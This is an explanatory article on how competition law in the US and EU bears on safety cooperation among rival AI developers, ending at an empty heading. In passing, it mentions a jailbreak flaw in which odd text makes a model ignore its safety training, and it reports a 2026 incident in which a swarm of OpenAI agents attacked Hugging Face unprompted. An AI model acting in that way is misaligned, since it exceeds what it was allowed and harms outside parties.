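# Antitrust law, cooperation between AI developers, and separate rules for narrow and general AI

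## How does competition law bear on AI safety?

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, stops rival companies from agreeing to compete less. Its usual targets are sellers who fix prices or divide up a market. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are also rivals, and since about 2019 researchers have argued that they should cooperate on safety. They might exchange test results, settle on common standards, or hold back a risky model until they know how to control it. Some of these arrangements would limit what the companies produce or how fast they produce it, which is close to what competition law exists to prevent. A measure meant to make AI safer may therefore be unlawful, or may look legally risky enough that a company's lawyers advise against it.

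### Why rivals might cut safety work that all of them want

Careful development takes time and money, because a developer has to test its system, study how people could misuse it, and sometimes delay a release or abandon a project. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, argues that competition can push this work below the level that the companies themselves would choose. If the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first, a company that cuts its testing gains on the others, which gives them a reason to cut theirs too. The paper calls this a race to the bottom on safety. It is an example of a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating.

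The table illustrates the mechanism with invented numbers. Two companies, A and B, are each preparing a new model, and each can either be careful or rush. A higher number means a better result for the company, and A's result comes first.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by rushing. A therefore gains one point by rushing whatever B does. The same reasoning applies to B, so both rush and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had been careful.

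Suppose the two chief executives meet and promise each other to be careful. The promise does not change the payoffs in the table. If B keeps its word, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful; if B breaks it, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will keep its word. Being careful is then worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, to A, and rushing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. More trust raises both values equally, so rushing is always worth 1 more.

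Changing the payoffs closes it. If a regulator or an enforceable contract takes two points from any company that rushes, rushing yields 2 against a careful rival and 0 against a rushing one, and being careful yields more in both cases. A milder penalty can work if the companies trust each other enough. If customers punish a company only when it rushed while its rival was careful, and that company loses 1.5 points, its payoff falls from 4 to 2.5. A then does better by being careful whenever it thinks the chance that B will be careful is above two thirds. Repetition also helps. If the same choice returns with every new model, and each company responds to one broken promise by rushing from then on, a company that cheats gains one point once and loses one point in every later round. The promise holds as long as a payoff in the next round counts for at least half as much as the same payoff today.

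That last remedy works only if each company can see what the other did, which is difficult in AI development. Askell and colleagues concede that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement to develop responsibly. They also compare two older self-regulation schemes, noting that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose members run American nuclear plants, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. They suggest this is probably because the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose real sanctions.

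Askell and colleagues call it an open question whether AI development has the structure of this table. Their analysis assumes that the first company to arrive gains at least a moderate advantage. Yet latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies find that their advantages often outweigh the leader's. Drug companies also race to market without racing to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because regulation and liability make unsafe products expensive for their makers. The table best describes what can happen where such outside pressures are weak. There are reasons to think they are weak in AI, because buyers can rarely judge how safe a complex model is and much of the possible harm would fall on people who never bought it.

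### The same table describes a price cartel

The same game can describe two filling stations on opposite sides of a road, where "careful" means keeping the price of petrol high and "rush" means undercutting the other station. If both keep prices high, each earns 3. If one undercuts, it takes most of the trade and earns 4 while the other earns 1. In a price war, both earn 2. The owners would like a binding promise to keep prices high, which would raise their earnings from 2 to 3, but competition law deliberately prevents them from making one.

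The numbers are the same for both agreements, so the case for treating them differently has to rest on people the table leaves out. At the filling stations, those people are the motorists, who pay for every extra point the owners gain. Askell and colleagues use the price war as their example of a collective action problem with mostly good effects for the public. In the AI case, the table leaves out the people a faulty or misused model could hurt, many of them customers of neither company. Economists call such damage to third parties a negative externality, and where it is large, competition does not lead to the best outcome for society. Developers who make a safety agreement claim to be protecting these third parties.

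This is still only a claim, and the companies making it benefit if it is believed. Two developers who agree to go slowly may protect the public from a dangerous model, but they may also save the money they would have spent on racing, while customers wait longer for a better product. Askell and colleagues answer that companies can stop competing over who spends least on safety and still compete in research and development. That is convincing for an agreement to run a particular test before release, but less so where careful testing takes months, because the agreement then also partly determines when new products reach the market.

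### What the law forbids

In the United States, the central rule is Section 1 of the *Sherman Act*, which Congress passed in 1890. It prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, those words would outlaw much ordinary business, and the Supreme Court long ago limited them to unreasonable restraints. Courts use two methods to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

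Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain agreements without considering their effects or the reasons for them. The standard example is price fixing, such as when two competing bakeries agree not to sell a loaf for less than four dollars. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, also includes bid rigging and agreements to divide markets among the practices for which "no defense or justification is allowed". The bakeries therefore could not defend their agreement by arguing that the price is fair or that lower prices would reduce the quality of the bread.

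Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, by which a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. For example, two electricians who form a partnership stop competing with each other and will probably charge one price, but together they may do bigger jobs than either could do alone. Courts accept most partnerships. They might object if the two were the only electricians for a hundred miles, because the test depends on the parties' power in their market and on the agreement's effect on competition there. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *Antitrust Law* (2025), American cases generally depend on effects on consumer welfare, total economic welfare or innovation, and wider social or political goals carry little weight. It is therefore not obvious that a court would count a lower risk of catastrophe for the general public as a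 benefit of an agreement between AI developers.

Federal agencies, states and private parties can all bring antitrust cases. The Department of Justice enforces the Sherman Act and can prosecute violations as crimes. A company faces a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual faces a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison. The maximum fine can rise to twice the conspirators' gain or twice their victims' loss if either exceeds $100 million. Prosecutors normally bring criminal charges only for intentional and clear violations, and most government cases are civil. The FTC can challenge the same conduct under its own statute, which bans unfair methods of competition. State attorneys general may sue on behalf of their residents, and most states also have their own antitrust laws. Under the U.S. Code section *Suits by persons injured* (2024), anyone whose business or property is harmed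 by a violation may sue and recover three times the loss, plus attorney's fees. A customer or a smaller rival can therefore sue a group of AI developers even if federal officials approve of what the developers did.

The corresponding rule in the European Union is Article 101 of the *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (consolidated version, 2020). It prohibits agreements and concerted practices between companies, and decisions by their associations, that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". The words "technical development" could cover a joint decision to hold back AI capabilities. Prohibited agreements are automatically void.

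Article 101 also allows exemptions from its prohibition for agreements that improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress, and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. The restrictions in such an agreement must be indispensable to those aims, and the agreement must not let the parties eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. Developers could try to argue that safer models are a form of technical progress that benefits consumers. An agreement whose main purpose is to slow progress would be harder to fit into that wording.

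### How the concern reached AI policy

The 2019 paper on cooperation discussed antitrust law only briefly. It recommended joint research on safety, provided that companies carried it out in a way that promoted competition and complied with the law. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) devoted an appendix to the subject. That report, by several dozen researchers from companies, universities and institutes, proposed ways to make developers' claims checkable, such as outside audits, organised attempts to make a system misbehave, and the sharing of incidents. One of the questions behind it, which follows directly from the payoff table, was how a developer can verify that its competitors follow good practice and are not cutting corners to get ahead.

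Cooperating on safety can require rival AI developers to share information, and Brundage and colleagues recognised that this could raise antitrust issues even when the purpose was good. They reported that American courts had consistently rejected defences based on safety. Their leading example was *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, in which an engineers' association defended a restraint on price competition by arguing that it would make engineering unsafe to compete on price. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was dangerous, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition by passing the antitrust laws.

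In the appendix, Brundage and colleagues thought that AI companies could cooperate lawfully under the right procedures, since American authorities accept that competitors who work together can create new products, share useful know-how and save costs. They also warned that companies must not use the goal of checkable claims as cover for practices that hurt consumers. Their list of possible harms from collaboration includes slower progress, along with weaker competition on price and output. People who believe that AI is advancing too fast to be safe see slower progress as the benefit of collaboration, and much of the later argument is about this disagreement. Hua and Belfield soon took up the European side of it in *AI & Antitrust*, and judged the conflicts between competition law and AI cooperation significant but underexplored.

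### Exemption, safe harbour, guidance and waiver

People who want competition law to allow safety cooperation ask for several different things, and they often use the name of one for another. Suppose four developers want to tell one another about newly found ways to trick their models into giving dangerous advice.

Congress could use an antitrust exemption, normally a statute, to take such exchanges out of antitrust law altogether, so that neither a federal agency nor a private plaintiff could win a federal antitrust case over them. European lawyers also use "exemption" for agreements that meet the conditions in Article 101. According to the law firm Willkie, an agreement can qualify on its own facts, or automatically if it is of a type described in a "block exemption" regulation.

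An antitrust safe harbour leaves the law in force but protects conduct that meets certain conditions. If the four developers meet them, for example by exchanging technical details but never prices or release plans, courts presume the exchange lawful or the agencies commit not to challenge it. A safe harbour created by statute can give more protection than one created by an agency, because a statute can bind courts and private plaintiffs, while an agency can generally promise only that it won't bring a challenge itself.

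Guidance, in which an agency explains how it reads the law, is weaker still. In 2014 the FTC and the Department of Justice issued a joint statement on companies that share information about cyberthreats. The agencies called such sharing "highly unlikely to lead to a reduction in competition", but the statement was neither binding nor enforceable (Brookings, *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, 2024). Agencies also give guidance on individual plans. The FTC gives advisory opinions on proposed conduct, and the Department of Justice issues business review letters, in which it states whether it intends to challenge an arrangement that a company has described to it.

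"Antitrust waiver" is the loosest of these terms and has no fixed legal meaning. In 2026, as leaders of AI companies called for a coordinated slowdown, it came to mean government permission to hold certain safety talks. The term could refer to a full exemption enacted by Congress or to a letter from the Department of Justice, which would leave states, customers and competitors free to sue.

"Safe harbour" is also a term in liability law, where it has nothing to do with agreements between rivals. A liability safe harbour exempts a defined class of AI systems or developers from a stricter standard of liability for harm, usually strict liability, under which an injured person need not prove that the developer was at fault. An antitrust safe harbour would protect the four developers when they exchange their findings, while a liability safe harbour might protect the maker of a program that looks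 for tumours in X-ray images, whether or not that maker deals with competitors.

### Narrow and general systems

Proposals for a liability safe harbour usually depend on how general an AI system is. Narrow AI is built for one task or a small family of tasks. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other biological molecules. General-purpose AI can do a wide range of tasks, including some its developer did not specifically train it for. For example, a single language model behind ChatGPT can translate a contract, find an error in a computer program and plan meals.

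Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a more contested term. Many writers use it for a system that matches people across most intellectual work. The physicist Anthony Aguirre reserves it for systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He has proposed strict liability for the most general systems and a safe harbour for narrow ones. By his definition, a chatbot with very broad knowledge is not AGI if it can do little without a person directing each step. A chess program is not AGI either, however well it plays, because it can do nothing else.

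In 2019, Askell and colleagues expected irreversible or catastrophic failures to become more likely as AI systems grew more capable and general, because people would rely on them in more areas of life, including those where failure would do the most damage.

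## Which forms of cooperation between AI developers could break competition law?

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that courts would uphold most safety cooperation between AI developers under the rule of reason in American antitrust law. The legal risk comes mainly from arrangements in which a company gives up a decision it would otherwise make alone, above all whether and when to release a model.

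A court would look for specific harms to competition, which an agreement can cause even if its signers all meant well. Felstead, a lawyer at the Center for Law & AI Risk, discusses limits on output, price fixing, market division and the exchange of sensitive information. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examine fourteen proposed forms of cooperation under European law and also warn about arrangements that shut out other companies.

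| Harm | How it could arise in safety work | Usual American test |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on output | Developers agree to delay releases or to cap what their models can do | Per se rule |
| Price fixing | Two developers agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that both can afford safety research | Per se rule |
| Market division | One developer keeps to business customers and another to consumers, to avoid duplicated work | Per se rule |
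| Exchange of sensitive information | Engineers discussing a flaw also mention launch dates or pricing plans | Rule of reason, unless the exchange supports a cartel |
| Exclusion of outsiders | A few large developers write a standard that newcomers cannot meet or cannot see | Rule of reason for most standards, per se rule for some boycotts |

European law makes a similar distinction. An agreement restricts competition "by object" if it is so harmful by nature that the European Commission, which enforces the rule, does not have to prove any effect on the market. Agreements to limit output fall into this category, and so can exchanges of information that make a rival's behaviour easier to predict. For other agreements, the Commission has to show a restriction "by effect", using evidence about the market.

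### Warnings about flaws and incidents

Suppose a developer discovers that a few lines of odd text make its model ignore its safety training, and it warns rivals whose models may have the same weakness. The companies have not agreed to sell less, charge more or delay a release. Felstead lists sharing incident reports among the forms of cooperation that are unlikely to raise serious concerns, and a court would probably apply the rule of reason.

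Warning other developers about a safety flaw could raise competition concerns if the warning also reveals commercially sensitive information. Competition depends partly on rivals not knowing each other's plans, and Hua and Belfield describe two ways in which shared information can weaken it. Companies that can predict each other's behaviour can begin to coordinate, and members of an existing cartel can use the information to detect anyone breaking its terms. Sensitive information includes prices, costs, sales, customer lists, research programmes and product plans. Text that defeats a model's safeguards reveals little of this. But an incident report might also disclose that the flaw appeared in a model due out in March and will take three months to repair, which a rival could use to time its own launch.

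Under the European rules, exchanging information is riskier if the information is secret, recent and specific to one company, and if the companies involved hold a large part of the market. Hua and Belfield put the threshold at a combined market share of about 10 per cent, which a group of leading developers would probably exceed. The Commission generally treats data more than a year old as historic, though AI data would go out of date much faster. A safety warning has to be recent and specific to be useful, so developers cannot avoid the risk by sharing only old averages. They can share only what the recipient needs to repair its own model. Figures on how much computing power each company uses need particular care, because computing is a key part of the cost of making a model.

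Some developers also pay outsiders who find and report flaws. These bounties raise little risk unless the finder is a competitor that reveals something about its own technology when explaining how it found the flaw. Even then, Hua and Belfield think the exchange could be justified if the finder discloses only what is needed to fix the flaw.

### Joint testing and pooled research

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, but only on models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may explain the limit, but cites no statement from either company confirming this. Testing before release would be more useful, because the developer could still change the model or hold it back. But it would also let a rival see what the next product can do and perhaps guess when it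 will arrive. The rule of reason would probably still apply, and the outcome would depend largely on who saw the results and what their employer could do with them.

Developers could also share computers for safety experiments, or jointly build a model used only to test other models. Here, authorities look for a loss of rivalry in research. Hua and Belfield explain that joint research becomes a problem when each partner could have developed the product alone, when the partners start working together shortly before launch, and when the companies left outside are too weak to compete. Two developers who jointly study how to detect deception in models, while each continues its own product programme, lose little of that rivalry. If they also agree that one will serve businesses and the other consumers, they have divided a market, and the per se rule applies despite the research project.

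One of the European block exemptions covers joint research. Under the 2010 regulation that Hua and Belfield used, partners improving an existing technology qualified if their combined market share was at most 25 per cent. For a wholly new product, the exemption lasted through the research and for seven years after the first sale. In both cases the partners could not limit output or sales, or stop each other from doing research in unrelated fields. Hua and Belfield doubted that a leading AI developer would stay under the 25 per cent limit. The Commission adopted a new regulation in 2023, so these figures come from the older text.

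Joint projects often require researchers to spend time at the other company, where they will learn about its technology and plans. European law can treat this exchange of information as an ancillary restraint, which falls outside the prohibition if the main project is lawful. The exchange qualifies only if the project would be impossible without it, not merely harder, and the companies share no more than the project needs. Hua and Belfield recommend placing visiting researchers in safety teams, away from sales and marketing. They still expect leaks, because people who work together every day tend to talk about more than the project.

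### Common safety standards

A safety standard affects products more directly than shared research does. It might specify how to measure a model's resistance to misuse, or which records a developer has to keep. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court observed that companies which agree on a product standard implicitly agree not to make or buy certain products. As *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (O'Keefe, 2021) points out, the Court added that private safety standards can significantly benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure prevents members with an interest in stifling competition from biasing the result. The Court said this was why most lower courts had applied the rule of reason to such standards. The remark did not decide the case, but it describes the kind of standard that AI developers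 would want to defend.

The corresponding European guidance, as Hua and Belfield report it, asks whether a standard is likely to give its sponsors market power. If it is, they can still stay outside Article 101 by meeting four requirements:

- members remain free to develop products that do not follow the standard;
- all competitors in the affected markets can take part in choosing it;
- the procedure is open and transparent;
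- outsiders can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

Hua and Belfield applied this list to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit association of technology companies, charities and academic groups. Its standards were voluntary, and anyone could read them on its website. It held public consultations but no formal vote, and Hua and Belfield could not tell how it weighed the responses. They suggested that it publish its procedure. For comparison, they pointed to the IEEE, an engineering association that sets technical standards by formal vote and allows appeals.

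Openness matters because even a standard sincerely meant to improve safety can favour the companies that wrote it. For example, a test that works with only one auditing program forces other companies to buy that program, even if their own is equally good. If customers start requiring a certificate, a company that cannot obtain one loses access to the market.

### Rivals as inspectors

One proposal for checking whether developers follow standards is that they inspect one another, since few outsiders have the skill to do it. Mutual inspection is difficult for competition law because members of a price cartel also need to monitor one another. A developer that inspects its rival's safety work may also learn how the rival's unreleased system performs and what its researchers plan to try next.

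An American court would probably judge the inspection under the rule of reason, unless its purpose was to enforce an agreement that the per se rule condemns. In Europe, Hua and Belfield expect direct inspection by a rival to fail legal scrutiny if an independent body could do the job, because the developers would then not need to exchange secrets. They recommend a research institute or an association, which could publish whether each developer had kept its commitments without passing on technical details.

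An exchange of information between competitors can still be unlawful if it goes through an intermediary. In 2008 a European court upheld a finding against AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had helped run a cartel in organic peroxides, even though it did not sell the chemicals. An AI auditor therefore has to be independent of the companies that pay it, and should pass on commercial information only in anonymous or combined form. If only rivals have the skill to inspect, they should sign contracts that allow them to use what they learn only for the inspection.

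### Shared conditions for release

The mildest arrangement in this group is for a developer to warn rivals before it publishes. OpenAI staff recommended better channels between developers after releasing the language model GPT-2 in 2019, because they had not known whether or how soon others would publish similar systems. With advance notice, a rival could point out a danger before publication. Hua and Belfield consider such notices riskier than most other exchanges because they concern future products and give the two companies an occasion to agree on a delay. If the companies talk and then disagree about whether to release, they have not agreed to limit output, but they have still exchanged research plans. Sending the draft to an independent body that applies published criteria would be safer.

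Developers might go further and promise not to release certain research or models at all. Hua and Belfield say this could be a restriction by object under Article 101. They also see room for abuse, because the line between dangerous and harmless research is vague and large companies could draw it where it hurts a newcomer. They suggest asking whether a milder measure would be enough, such as publishing a paper without its dangerous passages or showing it only to a trusted group.

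American courts ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output under the per se rule. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about college sports, the Supreme Court described two situations in which a court may decline to apply it. Judges may have too little experience with an arrangement to presume that it does harm, or the product may be impossible without some agreement between competitors. Football teams, for example, have to agree on the number of players to hold a match. An AI company can build a model without its rivals' consent, so developers would have to argue mostly that their arrangement is too new for courts to presume harm.

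Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests would strengthen developers' case for the rule of reason. He is more worried by schemes in which one developer's failed test obliges the others to stop work, because the result at one company then limits output at another. Such schemes come close to being agreements on the pace of development, which carry the greatest legal risk.

### The engineers' safety defence

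Developers in court would want to argue that they restricted competition because it was making AI dangerous. The main obstacle to that defence is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's canon of ethics forbade members to submit competitive bids. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978)*, engineers could not quote a price before a client had hired them, so clients could not compare prices when choosing an engineer. The federal government brought a civil suit to have the canon struck down.

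The society answered that the canon protected the public. It argued that engineers who had to compete on price would submit deceptively low bids and then be tempted to do inferior work that could endanger public safety and health. The argument had some basis, since a client may be unable to judge the quality of a design, and the people who later use a bridge have no part in choosing its engineer.

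The Supreme Court rejected the defence without deciding whether price competition led to worse bridges. It was willing to assume that competition sometimes has bad consequences. But under the rule of reason, judges examine how a restraint affects competition, and the Court held that Congress had left them no power to consider whether competition itself is good or bad. The Court called the society's argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It added that exceptions for "potentially dangerous goods and services" would amount to repealing the statute.

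The Court left room for ethical rules that regulate and promote competition, and it named deception by professionals as a proper subject for them. A rule against lying about a bid could therefore be lawful, unlike a ban on bidding. The ruling also didn't require any engineer to bid. Quinn (1980) told fellow engineers in *The United States Supreme Court Decision* that the society had only lost the power to stop members who wished to bid.

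AI developers say that a race in capabilities leads each of them to spend too little on safety, and O'Keefe notes that this closely resembles the engineers' claim about low bids. A court that follows the 1978 decision will not weigh evidence that the race is dangerous, however good the evidence is. The Court's words about dangerous goods are not confined to price, though developers might argue that their agreement concerns only the quality of a product, whereas the engineers' canon suppressed price competition. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Court applied the same reasoning to dentists who had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers and who claimed to be protecting the quality of care.

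The decision leaves developers free to argue that their agreement improves competition. For example, a common test may help customers compare models or stop a company from selling a dangerous model as a safe one. The decision also leaves each developer free to hold back its own model, just as each engineer remained free not to bid.

### The room that courts leave to professions

The engineers had relied on *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), in which a couple buying a house challenged the minimum fees that the state's lawyers had set for legal work. The Supreme Court ruled that this was illegal price fixing and that professions are not exempt from antitrust law. However, it said in a footnote that courts may need to treat some of a profession's practices differently from those of an ordinary business because of the profession's public-service role.

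Later cases partly clarified that footnote. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), chiropractors challenged a canon under which doctors were to base their practice on science and not associate professionally with anyone who did otherwise. A federal appeals court declined to apply the per se rule because the questions were delicate and novel. *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999) concerned a dentists' code that banned certain advertisements promising low prices. The Supreme Court held that the ban required more than a "quick look", a shortened review for restraints whose harm is obvious. Patients know far less than dentists about the quality of treatment, so limits on misleading advertisements might help them choose.

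Drawing on these decisions, O'Keefe imagines a professional body of AI engineers whose code of ethics forbids members to build unsafe AI. To receive rule-of-reason treatment, he argues, the rule would have to come from a professional body, avoid any direct effect on price or the level of output, and correct a market failure. He thinks an AI code could plausibly meet all three conditions. The Supreme Court has already called engineering a learned profession. A ban on defective systems, in his view, would not limit how many sound ones companies sell. It could also correct a market failure, because engineers know much better than their clients whether a system is safe.

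O'Keefe cites the engineers' society itself as support, since its current code requires members to put public safety first. In 2008 its ethics board advised that an engineer could not delete emergency exit lights from a design to save money. In 2015 it advised that a computer engineer could not write a program that would understate the pollution from power generators. O'Keefe knew of no antitrust suit against an engineering code apart from the 1978 case. This is only mildly reassuring, because a ban on a leading AI model could cost other businesses much more than a rule about exit lights and give them more reason to sue.

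The step about output is the most doubtful. If an unsafe model would have competed with other models on the market, keeping it out helps the companies that sell those other models. The argument also depends on engineers making the promise as a profession. If their employers signed it, it would look like an ordinary agreement between competing businesses. O'Keefe acknowledges a further difficulty with the market failure. He reads *California Dental* as requiring that the benefits go to consumers, so the risk that unsafe AI poses to the general public cannot justify the agreement. His reasoning would help a hospital that cannot tell whether a diagnostic model is reliable, but it does much less for people who might die in an epidemic that someone else started with a model's help. O'Keefe claims only that there is a respectable argument for avoiding the per se rule, and he does not predict that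 the agreement would then be upheld.

### The European exemption and two long-range promises

European law is more open to the idea that benefits can justify an agreement between rivals. The companies must prove, with what European courts call "convincing arguments and evidence", that the agreement meets all four conditions of Article 101(3). Safety can count as the progress that the first condition requires. In 1994 the Commission approved a joint venture in car glass partly because the new glass would protect drivers better. The companies must show how the agreement produces the gain, how large the gain is and how likely it is.

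The consumers who must receive a fair share are the users of the products in the affected market, and their gain must outweigh what they lose through higher prices or lower output. A restriction is not indispensable if a realistic method that restricts competition less would achieve the same level of safety. The last condition is that the agreement must not eliminate competition, and whether it does depends on how many viable rivals stay outside it.

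The condition about consumers raises the same problem as *California Dental*. A safer model benefits its users, but it is unclear whether benefits to people outside the market count, even if those people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

Hua and Belfield test these conditions on the Assist Clause in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that shared its values if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Article 101 does not cover a promise that one company makes alone. If OpenAI persuaded a rival to adopt the same promise, the two would have an agreement not to compete, which could break the law as soon as they made it, even if the trigger never occurred. Companies can also coordinate through public statements. In a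 2016 case, the Commission took the preliminary view that container shipping lines had signalled to one another by announcing future price increases.

To carry out the promise, OpenAI and the leading project would probably need to do joint research, and they would have to prove that this made AI safer. Hua and Belfield think this would be easiest if the two brought different skills to the work. It would be harder to prove that safety had improved simply because the race had slowed, since competition authorities normally expect a race to give buyers better products, including safer ones. The arrangement is also more likely to be lawful if more strong competitors remain outside it, but it would then slow the race less.

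Hua and Belfield advise companies to cooperate early, and to move the assisting company's researchers into safety work instead of closing its AI programme. Early cooperation is difficult under the clause in OpenAI's charter, which was written for the last two years before AGI. Felstead reaches a similar result in American law from the clause's wording. OpenAI could stop competing unilaterally, but it could hardly assist another project without that project's consent, and the charter refers to "case-by-case agreements". He adds that the charter never defines a safety-conscious project or says when one is close to AGI, so the clause may never take effect.

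Windfall commitments carry less risk. A developer promises to give away part of its profits if they ever pass a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars or 1 per cent of world output. If it makes the promise to a charitable trust that does no business of its own, there is no agreement between competitors. But developers may refuse to sign unless their rivals do, and an understanding that they will all sign could fall under Article 101. The concern is that each would hold back sales to stay below the threshold. Hua and Belfield rate the risk as low, because the Commission would need solid evidence that companies were likely to behave this way. The risk is lower still if developers give away only a share of the profits above the threshold, and that share rises in steps.

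### A common test, with and without a release clause

Suppose three developers, which together make most of the leading models, worry that a model could help an untrained person produce a dangerous pathogen. They ask outside biologists to design a test for this. Each developer has its next model tested and publishes the result, but remains free to release the model whatever the result.

In the United States, this is a product standard of the kind described in *Allied Tube*, and a court would probably apply the rule of reason. The test lets customers compare models on a point they could not check themselves. The court would look at whether smaller developers can take the test on the same terms, and whether the three companies learn anything about one another that the public does not. Publishing the results helps with the second concern. The test questions may have to stay secret for safety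 reasons, in which case an independent laboratory could run the test for any developer that asks. In Europe, the arrangement would probably fall outside Article 101 for the same reasons, and because the standard is voluntary.

The three developers now add a clause that none of them will release a model that fails the test. A developer that would have released a failing model, perhaps with a warning, has promised its competitors that it will not. Customers lose a product they might have bought, and a drug company that had planned to use it might sue for three times its loss. The clause can be read as an agreement to limit output, which would put it under the per se rule in the United States and in the "by object" category in Europe. If the developers answer that unrestrained competition would put dangerous models on the market, they are making the same argument that the engineers made in 1978,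 which the Supreme Court rejected.

A better argument for the companies is that every product standard keeps some products off the market, and this one excludes only models with a specific defect. O'Keefe's distinction between a defective product and the level of output supports this argument, although he developed it for professional bodies, not companies. Which of the two readings a court chose would probably depend on the details. The case for the rule of reason is stronger if the biologists set the pass mark, if a developer can repair its model and retake the test at any time, and if one company's failure does not affect the others. It is much weaker if the companies negotiated the pass mark themselves, with their own unreleased models in mind, or if they all have to wait when one fails.

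The developers would have trouble with Article 101(3) even if the test were excellent. The Commission could ask why they had to withhold the whole model instead of blocking its answers on dangerous biology or releasing it only to vetted laboratories. A clause that allows release once such safeguards bring the model up to the pass mark would be easier to defend as indispensable. The developers would still need to show that users of AI, and not only the wider public, were better off.

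They could avoid most of this by keeping the common test and dropping the clause. Each developer would decide, without discussing it with the others, to publish a policy against releasing models that fail. American law requires an agreement for this kind of violation, and Felstead notes that courts have declined to find one merely because competitors act alike. European law also does not prohibit genuinely independent decisions. But a developer could then abandon its policy as soon as a rival pulled ahead, which the binding clause was meant to prevent.

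## Could rival developers lawfully agree to slow down together?

Any developer may slow down on its own, but less careful rivals might then overtake it. A pacing agreement, in which rivals promise one another to limit how fast they make their models more capable, would address that risk. But it is also the form of safety cooperation that American antitrust law is least likely to permit. A court would probably find a bare promise to slow down illegal under the per se rule. Developers would have a better chance if they agreed on safety work and accepted whatever delay it caused. A case on the subject has been before a federal court in California since September 2026.

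### A letter and a three-step plan

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed and 1,224 people signed, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among the signers, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone, and did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording,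 according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

Six weeks later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed an actual slowdown. He gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. Pacing, as he uses the word, doesn't mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. His plan has three steps:

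1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

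Anthropic committed to the first step, embedded evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. The law firm Holland & Knight points out that this step requires no coordination between competitors. The second step does, and Amodei conceded that some of the most useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging". He wanted the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as CBS News quoted him in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

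A waiver in those words would cover only the companies' discussions. If they agreed to cap their training runs, that agreement would need separate protection. By early October, AI companies were asking Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, as Koenig reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal*, 2026). He said OpenAI saw no need for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal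 agreement*, 2026).

### Why slower progress counts as lower output

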